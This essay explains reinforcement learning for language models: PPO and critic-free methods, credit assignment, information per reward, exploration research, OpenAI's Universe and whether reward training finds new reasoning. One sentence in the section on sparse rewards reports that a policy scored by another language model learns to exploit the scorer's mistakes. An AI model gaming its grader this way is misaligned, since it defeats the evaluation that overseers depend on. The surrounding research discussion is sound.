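Clipping deals with the size of the updates. An agent collects its own data, so one bad update can produce a policy that gathers useless experience from then on. *Lessons from John Schulman*, a collection of notes on his papers and interviews, gives this kind of collapse as the motivation for more stable methods. PPO makes several updates from each batch of data, and for every action it tracks the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the current policy and its probability when the agent took it. The quantity to be maximized is

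min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well. Once the updates have raised that probability to 0.12, raising it further brings no gain, so the push stops. For an action that turned out badly, the push stops at 0.08.

### Taking PPO apart

PPO for RLHF needs a lot of memory because it keeps up to four large networks loaded: the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many early projects built on PPO because ChatGPT was known to use a variant of it, and later ones moved to simpler methods that use less memory because they don't need a critic.

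Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested in *Back to Basics* whether the parts were worth keeping. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Pythia and Llama, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline and never replaces the actual outcome, and it fell steadily as they lowered λ toward 0. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time per batch, and turning it off slightly improved the results.

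They also questioned whether each token should count as a separate action. Adding a token changes the text in a completely predictable way, and the only meaningful reward comes at the end, so one can treat the whole answer as a single action, as in the derivation above, and do without a critic that judges half-finished answers. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets, models trained with the simpler methods won more often.

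| Method | Use of a critic | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and partial substitute for the outcome | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient on each token | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE on the whole answer | None; the baseline is a running average of rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, four answers per prompt | None; the baseline comes from the other answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

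Ahmadian and colleagues report that the most basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, although the win rates they list give 2.8 at the lower end. The largest gap, from the Llama conversations, needs some caution because the PPO model's answers there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the basic policy gradient and 61 for the leave-one-out method. That PPO run had probably converged on very short replies, and better tuning might have helped. PPO still lost all three comparisons, however, and a method that only specialists can tune is at a practical disadvantage anyway.

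Ahmadian and colleagues explain that a pretrained policy already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. After "The capital of France is", for example, only one or two tokens are likely. Samples from such a policy resemble each other, so their gradients vary much less than those of a robot policy that starts with random movements. The critic therefore has little noise to remove, and the bias it adds brings no benefit. The policy also changes slowly from one batch to the next, which is why clipping was so rarely active. Earlier researchers had reported that REINFORCE failed on text, but Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those researchers had started from random or weak networks.

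RLHF researchers had likewise told Irpan that the choice of algorithm mattered little. But the experiments covered short answers, with at most 512 tokens of context, and used a reward model that gave every answer a graded score. Reasoning models later wrote answers many times as long, and their reward was often only a 1 or a 0.

### Four answers to one problem

Without a critic, a natural source for the baseline is the other answers to the same prompt. For example, a model might attempt a math problem four times, and a program might give the attempts rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

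REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other three. For the first answer, the others average (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or one third, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For the second, the others average (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds, so its advantage is −0.67. The third answer also has an advantage of −0.67, and the fourth has 0.67. Leaving each answer out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because the baseline does not depend on that answer.

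DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average) / standard deviation

Here the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped ratio to every token, using the same advantage for all tokens in an answer.

| Rewards | Leave-one-out, right answers | Leave-one-out, wrong answers | GRPO, right answers | GRPO, wrong answers |
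|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Both methods reinforce a rare success more strongly than a common one, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the difference. In the last row, every answer's reward equals the average, so the advantages and the gradient are all zero and the model learns nothing from the four attempts. (GRPO would divide zero by zero here, so programs add a tiny number to the denominator.) The same happens when all the answers are right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, it has an 85% chance of failing them all. These methods therefore need problems of suitable difficulty, whereas PPO's critic can give a non-zero advantage even to a single answer.

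### Why critics did badly on text

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is crude. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, its second step contains the crucial idea and raises the chance to 90%, and the remaining steps are routine. An ideal critic would credit the second step with 0.5 and the others with almost nothing. GRPO rewards all the steps equally, including harmless detours. Reinforcement learning textbooks treat credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward, as a central difficulty, so the success of methods that ignore it surprised people trained in the field.

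Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics and compared the PPO critic's predictions with the real chances of success. The predictions were often wrong, and the critic barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps. Removing such a critic does little harm to performance, which would explain why the simpler methods performed about as well as PPO.

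VinePPO replaced the critic with a direct measurement. To estimate how promising a half-finished answer was, it had the model finish the answer several times and took the share of correct results. The name comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO, Schulman's 2015 algorithm, which did the same thing with simulated robots. That variant was rarely used, because few environments let the program return to an arbitrary moment and continue from there. With text, this is always possible, because the complete state is the text so far.

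With the same number of training answers per question, this version of PPO beat ordinary PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each update took longer because of the extra sampling, but the method passed the others' best results in as little as a third of the time. The comparison was fair because Kazemnejad and colleagues had first tuned ordinary PPO extensively. The result suggests that experienced practitioners were right to care about credit assignment, even though the critic they had always used for it failed. Ahmadian and colleagues saw no benefit from judging partial answers, but their tasks had few steps at which an answer could clearly succeed or fail.

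Other researchers improved the critic instead. In *VAPO* (2025), the Seed team at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with answers that could be very long. Ordinary PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. The team traced part of the failure to the fact that developers usually create the critic by copying the reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so a critic copied from it initially predicts poorly how an answer will turn out.

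The usual λ of 0.95, which had worked well for robots, was also part of the problem. The final reward was the only reliable information available for training, but it was multiplied by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, by the time it reached a token 100 steps earlier. For most of a long answer, the training signal therefore came almost entirely from the critic's predictions, which were bad.

The team first trained the critic alone, on answers from a fixed policy, until its predictions were reasonable. They then used a λ of 1 for the critic's own training, so that it learned from actual results. For the policy they made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

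λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant. If α were 0.05, λ would be 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. They also borrowed from critic-free methods, for instance by sampling several answers per problem and by giving each token equal weight, where averaging within each answer first had made the tokens of long answers count for less. The score rose from 5 to 60, about 10 points above DAPO, the best critic-free method at the time. The second comparison says more about the value of a critic, because many of the changes behind the larger rise would help any method. The 10 points are not a clean measure either, since *VAPO* also added a term that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers.

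### When a critic earns its place

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, worked out a condition under which a critic helps. Their measure is the explained variance, which compares the spread of the critic's errors with the spread of the actual results G:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

If half the attempts succeed, the variance of the results is 0.25. A critic whose errors have a variance of 0.20 then has an explained variance of 0.2 and removes noise from the updates. If the errors have a variance of 0.30, the explained variance is −0.2, and the critic makes the updates noisier than a simple group average would.

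When they trained a model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, the measure stayed low for about the first 150 updates, and progress was slow and unstable. Using the group average during the early updates, or first training the critic alone for 200 steps, sped up learning. They also added random noise to the predictions of a critic that had already become accurate. Performance fell as the noise increased, which is good evidence that the critic's quality itself affected the results.

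EVPO computes the explained variance at each update and uses the critic only when that value is positive. The EVPO paper compares its method with PPO and GRPO on four tasks.

| Best success rate | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

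PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three tasks with many rounds of action and response, and the two were level on mathematics. The models were small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and each figure rests on only 32 test problems, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, because a critic can learn to recognize a hopeless position, such as a Sokoban crate stuck in the wrong corner. PPO had its largest lead on FrozenLake, a grid world with random movement. This fits an earlier argument by Ahmadian and colleagues that reducing variance would be worth some bias in a highly random environment, though they did not consider ordinary text generation to be one.

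These results are also a reason not to trust any fixed recipe. StarPO-S, a stabilized training method from the RAGEN project on language agents, scored 45.5% on Sokoban, better than PPO, but only 35.9% on FrozenLake, much worse than PPO. Pan and colleagues tuned the settings for each task but used the same settings for every method, which may have favored some methods.

Schulman seems to expect critics to come back for the same kind of reason. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a December 2025 interview, reports his view that value functions are underused on language models and will return as tasks take longer. daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends scaling RL and building research institutions* also lists their current unpopularity among the subjects he discussed. Both are brief paraphrases, so they are weak evidence of his reasons. His forecast is consistent with the results on Sokoban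 and WebShop, though nobody has published such a comparison on the largest models.

### How clipping became useful again

Clipping seemed unnecessary in 2024, when Ahmadian and colleagues updated the policy using answers it had just written. This method wastes time when answers are long, because each update has to wait for the slowest answer in the batch. Developers therefore often have some machines write answers continuously while others update the weights. The answers then come from a policy that is several updates old, and PPO's ratio ρ corrects for the difference. If the old policy was twice as likely as the current one to write a sample, that sample counts half as much. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* describes how the ratios can become extreme as the policies drift apart, which makes training unstable. Limiting ρ is one way to prevent this.

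The ratio can differ from 1 even when the policy has not changed. Developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model, and the two round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) splits the logarithm of the ratio into the real change in the policy and a gap due to numerical precision, which PPO cannot tell apart. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, puts the gap at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per token and writes that it does not average out over time as random noise would. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.11, which is about half the increase that an upper limit of 1.2 allows.

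The old form of clipping also had a defect that mattered more for language. With limits of 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Likely tokens therefore gain probability more easily than unlikely ones, and over many updates the model's answers lose their variety. DAPO raised the upper limit so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability in each update. It kept the lower limit tight, because loosening it would have let training reduce those tokens' probabilities to zero. ByteDance's critic-based method includes the same change.

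In a post that Backlist summarizes, Schulman attributed the renewed usefulness of the ratio and clipping to numerical error, asynchronous training, noise and effects on the variety of outputs, none of which the original paper had anticipated. Algorithms from robotics have therefore carried over as expected, but with changes. The policy gradient and the use of a baseline transferred directly, while the critic needed a different starting point and a different λ, and it remains optional for single answers to mathematics problems. Knowing what problem each part was meant to solve transferred best, because it told researchers when they could leave that part out. For example, the reinforcement learning experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which Schulman led in 2025, used a basic policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline. They kept PPO's ratio to correct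 for differences between the sampling and training programs, but had no critic.

### How little a final reward tells

All these methods learn from very little information. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy compared reinforcement learning on language models to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work on a problem for a minute, trying several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer. It then receives a single number, and training makes every token in the attempt more likely, including those in the wrong approaches. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had been useful. Karpathy said current models had no equivalent of this.

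By the derivation above, the method is still right on average. A wrong approach that lowers the chance of success will turn up more often in failed attempts, where training makes it less likely, and with enough samples these decreases outweigh the increases from successful attempts. This can take many attempts, and training never corrects a detour that does no harm to the final result. Karpathy accepted that the method works and can find solutions no person would have thought of, but he expected something better to replace it. He explained that scoring each step, the obvious alternative, is difficult because nobody knows a reliable automatic way to give partial credit, and when another language model does the scoring, the policy soon learns to exploit its mistakes.

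Schulman quantified the same complaint. In supervised learning, a model gets some information from every token in an example. In reinforcement learning, an attempt scored 1 or 0 provides at most one bit, whatever its length, because the model wrote the text itself. When an attempt runs to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning therefore provides roughly a thousandth as much information per token. In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which provided at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that used reinforcement learning alone, on 5.3 million attempts, which could have provided at most about two thirds of a megabyte.

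If so little information comes in, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store it. LoRA is a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or almost 17 million entries, the smallest version adds only 8,192 numbers. Applied to all the matrices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it has 3 million trainable weights, nearly ten times the number of bits available. On two sets of mathematics problems, it reached the same accuracy through reinforcement learning as training all 8 billion weights. When Schulman and his colleagues used supervised learning on large datasets, small LoRA additions did worse than full training, as expected if they had too little capacity to store the information. This contrast strengthens the argument, since LoRA might have worked in reinforcement learning for some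 unrelated reason.

One bit per attempt is also a generous estimate. A result carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. In general, a result with probability of success p carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which comes to about 0.08 when p is 1%. *Bits per sample* argues along these lines that people who complain about the computing cost of each attempt have noticed only half the problem, because for most of training each attempt also carries much less information than a supervised example. Progress is slowest on exactly the problems that the model most needs to learn.

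In July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* still described the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling, because an attempt might run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in one number. A few bits can select a combination of steps that the model would almost never have produced before, so such figures do not show that reward training can only bring out abilities the model already has, as some people conclude. But two thirds of a megabyte could hardly contain the mathematics that R1-Zero used, so most of it must have been in the pretrained network already.

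## Exploration and the failure of OpenAI's Universe

An agent that gets one bit of information per attempt learns slowly, and it has nothing to learn from if it never succeeds. Researchers who trained agents on games called this the problem of sparse reward, and many of them saw exploration as the main obstacle to more capable agents. In 2016, OpenAI's Universe tried to extend agents from games to ordinary computer use, where exploration was even harder. Language models later overcame this obstacle with knowledge from text, which exploration researchers had not been relying on.

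### Paying an agent for novelty

The standard example was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in an underground temple with 24 rooms on its first level. The player must avoid skulls and laser gates and collect keys that open doors. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing random buttons reaches the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

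The usual remedy was to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

r = e + i

Here e is the game's own reward and i is the bonus. In a small maze, the bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a square, so the fourth visit earns half as much as the first. In a game with rich images, almost no screen appears twice, so counting is useless. Some researchers instead based the bonus on the error of a network that predicts what the agent will see next. This error is high in unfamiliar places, but also wherever the outcome is random. An agent with this bonus could watch static on a television forever, because it would never learn to predict the next picture.

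Random network distillation gives the network a prediction problem in which chance plays no part. One network has random weights that never change, and it converts each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (Burda et al., 2018) introduced a bonus equal to the agent's error in predicting a fixed random network's output for each screen. The error shrinks on familiar screens and stays large on new ones. With this bonus, PPO averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human. When Burda and colleagues instead used a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, the agent scored only 400. It kept stepping back and forth on the boundary between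 two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict which room it would be in and kept earning the bonus.

The better bonus also had limits. Training took almost 2 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the agent did this only occasionally, by luck. On Pitfall!, another game with very sparse rewards, it earned no positive reward at all.

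In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attributed the poor exploration of earlier methods to two faults. An agent could lose track of a promising area after the exploration bonus there had run out, and random exploratory actions often killed it on the way back. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. It picks one, returns there by reloading a saved state of the game, and only then tries random actions. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image so that similar screens count as the same place. Once it has found high-scoring sequences of actions, a second stage trains a policy to imitate them and to cope with random disturbances.

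| Agent on Montezuma's Revenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen | 400 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, given the room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last score beats the human record of 1.2 million. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had scored more than 43,000 without such help and more than 650,000 with it. The comparison somewhat favors Go-Explore, because the other agents could not reload saved games. The method also worked outside games. In a simulation, a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and received a reward only at the end. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames, while the policies trained on Go-Explore's discoveries succeeded in 99% of trials.

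All these agents started with no knowledge of the world and made up for it by encountering a huge number of situations. A person who sees the first room of Montezuma's Revenge already knows that keys open doors and that a skull is probably dangerous, but exploration bonuses did not give the agents that knowledge.

### What Universe asked of its agents

On December 5, 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a software platform that turned about a thousand games and browser tasks into training environments for agents. Each agent saw the pixels of a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would, so it could in principle use any program. OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), set the goal of a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly. It compared the project to ImageNet, the image collection on which error rates had fallen from 28% to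 3% in six years.

Jack Clark, who worked on the launch and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that week that the new battleground in AI was environments and computation rather than static datasets (Clark, 2016, *Issue 19*). For the next several years this was wrong, as the systems that advanced most learned from a static dataset, the text of the internet. By 2025 his claim looked much better, as developers began to collect environments for training language models.

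Rewards were difficult to obtain in Universe. OpenAI could not read the score from a game's memory, as Atari researchers did, so it trained a separate neural network to read the score from the screen. Of the thousand Flash games in the first release, only 100 had a reward function. The games also ran in real time over a network, so the agent had to cope with varying delays.

Training still worked on some tasks. An agent learned Pong in an hour and reached +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. Human players scored −11 because the game ran too fast for them. Training also worked on several racing games after some standard adjustments. These games give frequent rewards, and a few random key presses are enough to earn some.

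OpenAI's first set of browser tasks, Mini World of Bits, had 80 small tasks that ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. An agent that starts with random weights cannot recognize a grey rectangle as a button or connect the word "reply" in its instructions with the same word on the screen. On a full-size screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, a random click would hit a button of 100 by 30 pixels about once in 260 tries. To answer an email, the agent has to choose the right message, open a reply, type the right text and send it, and it gets no reward for completing only some of these steps.

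OpenAI reported that some browser tasks posed difficult exploration problems for RL, but that agents could solve them by imitating human demonstrations. It found demonstrations "extremely useful" for giving an agent sensible behaviour before RL began. Developers later trained language models in a similar order, with imitation before RL. In 2016, however, each set of demonstrations taught an agent only a narrow skill.

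In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) created tasks that were closer to real web use. They paid crowdworkers to write questions that could be answered on real websites and to record themselves finding the answers with a keyboard and mouse. They also stored the websites' responses so that agents could practise on a fixed copy. Agents trained by imitation and RL completed a range of these tasks but did not learn to use the web in general.

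Later work shows how much help the agents needed. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, explain that a single mistake on a web task can ruin a sequence of actions, and that an agent stops improving if it never finds a successful sequence. They used demonstrations to restrict the kinds of action the agent could try at each step, such as clicking on a text box and then typing.

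*Learning to Navigate the Web* trained an agent without human demonstrations. The agent practised on artificially generated instructions and reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks. One set of forms allowed 14 million possible instructions, so the agent had learned more than a fixed sequence of clicks. RL could therefore solve small web tasks if researchers designed the practice carefully, but it did not produce an agent that could do the same on an unfamiliar website, which had been the purpose of Universe. OpenAI eventually moved on from Universe, and its page for the code now sends visitors to a later contest.

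### The arithmetic of a good prior

Suppose a task takes ten choices in a row, each choice has 20 options, and only one option is right each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

(1/20)¹⁰ ≈ 1/10¹³

At one attempt per second, the first success would take more than 300,000 years on average. Now suppose the agent begins with knowledge that gives each right choice a probability of 70%:

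0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

The agent succeeds about once in 35 attempts, so 64 attempts have an 84% chance of producing at least one success. From there, modest progress on each choice greatly raises the success rate on the whole task. If the agent makes each choice correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in nine attempts.

Real tasks are easier than this example, because several routes usually lead to the goal and many mistakes can be undone. The example still shows why better algorithms could not have made Universe succeed. Even with perfect credit assignment, a policy gradient update is zero when every reward is zero. A novelty bonus helps by sending the agent to new screens, but a computer can display an enormous number of them, and almost all are irrelevant to the task.

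### Three verdicts from people who were there or came after

Karpathy, who built the web agent, is the harshest critic of this period. In *AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the focus on games was a "misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and wanted an agent that did something like an accountant's work. But he also thinks his own project came so early that nobody should have been working on it. With random clicking and typing, he said, "your reward is too sparse and you just won't learn". He attributes this to the network lacking the representations it could later get from training on text.

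His account is a recollection, but the 2017 paper *World of Bits* supports part of it. The abstract said that simulated games lacked the realism of tasks people had created for their own purposes. It doesn't show that he knew then that a language model had to come first, and he doesn't claim that he did.

Schulman takes a kinder view of Universe, calling it "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early" in the interview summarized by TeamDay. Its interface of pixels, keyboard and mouse is much the same as the one computer-using language models now have, and researchers have returned to its goal of training one agent on many environments. He also thinks that a few people with full hindsight could have built something close to GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, and Universe lacked a language model, then a suitable one could have been available much sooner than "a decade" suggests, had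 the field known it would work.

Shunyu Yao, who worked on language agents before he joined OpenAI, generalizes the lesson in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors (what the agent knows before training). For decades researchers worked mainly on algorithms and treated the environment as given. OpenAI then shifted attention to environments with Gym, World of Bits and Universe. OpenAI succeeded at Dota and at controlling a robot hand, but it never came close to solving computer use, and its agents' skills did not transfer from one domain to another. Yao concludes that priors mattered most and algorithms least, the opposite of how the field had ranked them.

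Yao's account is persuasive about the result but a little unfair to the people involved. Yao writes that nobody paid any attention to priors, but when OpenAI announced Universe, it wrote that agents started from scratch and did not carry their experience to new tasks, and it proposed giving them reusable world knowledge. OpenAI had identified what was missing but wrongly expected agents to acquire it by playing many games. Several people credited on Universe soon helped find the better source of that knowledge. Alec Radford, who had worked on adding environments, led the work on the first GPT model in 2018, and Tom Brown, who had worked on demonstrations, was first author of the GPT-3 paper.

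Karpathy and Schulman agree that Universe came too early but disagree about whether that made it a bad idea. Karpathy's view is more useful for someone choosing a project in 2016, because a correct idea that nobody can yet carry out uses up years of work. After GPT-3, Schulman's is more useful because it implies that old failures are worth another try. The expectation that exploration would be the bottleneck was right for agents that start with random weights, but pretraining removed most of the problem in a way that few exploration specialists had expected.

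### Why a language model was not enough at first

Yao had tried adding a language model in 2019, soon after the release of GPT-2. His agent, CALM, played text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "open chest". GPT-2, fine-tuned on records of human play, suggested a short list of plausible commands, and an RL agent learned which to choose. This reduced the number of options, as in the calculation above. But the agent still needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help it with a new one.

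RL specialists would have found that normal, but Yao thought it strange because people can play a new adventure game reasonably well right away. He decided the difference was that people think between commands, while CALM could only choose the next command. A player might think that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that one may be in the locked chest, and then look for a key.

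He therefore proposed to treat reasoning as another kind of action. In the classical theory, this looks like a bad idea. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars, choosing at random earns half a million on average. Adding an unlimited number of empty boxes reduces that average to zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there are endlessly many of them and none changes the outside world.

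Yao replies that a pretrained model's thoughts are not random, because it was trained on many examples of people reasoning about dangers, tools and locked boxes. A familiar line of thought can make the right action more likely. If thinking raises the chance of each right choice from 50% to 70%, the success rate on a ten-step task rises from about one in a thousand to one in 35. He admits he cannot fully explain why this works so well, but his earlier experiments with a method called ReAct support it. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, a language model that wrote down thoughts between its commands completed 71% of the tasks with its best prompt, compared with 45% for the same model without thoughts.

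Yao thinks that with reasoning added, RL "finally generalizes". Ashvin Nair, who came to language models from robotics and worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI, is more doubtful. The description of his Latent Space interview, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), lists RL's failure to generalize beyond the training distribution as a topic. Both can be partly right. Yao's main evidence is that one training recipe now works in many domains. But developers usually apply the recipe to each of those domains, so its success does not show that skill in one carries over to another.

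### Computer use by 2026

Computer use is the clearest test of Schulman's claim that Universe was a good idea. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, has 369 tasks in real desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing browser settings. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. OpenAI reported 38% for its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. In March 2026 it reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the benchmark, slightly above the human score on the original version.

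OSWorld mostly counts full completion. A program inspects the final state of the computer, and a task with one wrong cell in the spreadsheet usually fails. Other tests give partial credit for each requirement that the agent meets. An agent that gets each of 50 requirements right 98% of the time, independently, would score 98% on average with partial credit but complete the whole task only 36% of the time. Partial credit is useful in training because it makes a sparse reward denser, but an employer who wants a flight booked needs the whole task completed.

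The benchmark also tests much less than a job requires. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents could not yet replace an intern, partly because they were poor at using computers and could not remember what they had been taught. He expected these problems to take about a decade to solve. The score of 75% a few months later suggests that he was too pessimistic about short computer tasks. It provides little evidence about memory, since each task starts afresh.

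### Does reward training find anything new?

AlphaGo found moves that surprised experts, and many people expected reward training to discover new ways of reasoning in language models. If a good prior does most of the exploring in advance, however, training might only make the model choose more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it counts as solved is

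1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise the score for one attempt and lower it for many.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve almost all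 the problems that the trained models could.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems that the models had solved. On one set of school problems, the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 they checked. Guessing was very unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer had to pass a set of tests. The researchers also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

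Six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results, all far below what the base model could reach with 256 attempts. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the solutions contained methods the base model lacked.

These experiments are strong evidence about the training runs they cover, but their implications for a model's ability depend on how many attempts it is reasonable to allow. A random agent leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge once every few million steps, and nobody would say that it can play the game. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain a solution given enough attempts, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. Still, a user without an automatic checker gets little from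 one correct answer among a thousand. Training that makes the model give that answer reliably is a real gain, even if the model could already produce the method before training.

A team at Nvidia responded with ProRL, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts the team allowed. Gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model had already done well, extra training barely improved performance over many attempts or even reduced it, consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

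Such long training requires intervention along the way. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a run whose scores on programming problems suddenly collapsed. The remedy was to reset the optimizer and replace the model used for the KL penalty with a newer version, so that the penalty no longer pulled the policy back toward its old behaviour. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. Neither result refutes the earlier experiments, which left open what longer training might do. Failing every attempt also does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

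Part of the disagreement concerns how quickly a model stops exploring. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it usually falls quickly during RL. In May 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues found that performance R and entropy H in their experiments followed a simple curve:

R = −a eᴴ + b

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and dataset. Performance rises as entropy falls, but entropy cannot go below zero, so R cannot exceed b − a. The model in effect uses up its variety to gain accuracy and then stops improving. A game agent with random weights has the opposite problem, because it tries a wide range of actions but rarely finds good ones. Lost variety does not explain all of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices random enough to match its base model's entropy, the trained model did slightly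 better over many attempts but still solved fewer problems than the base model.

In June 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened something the model already tended to do, such as reasoning in computer code. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

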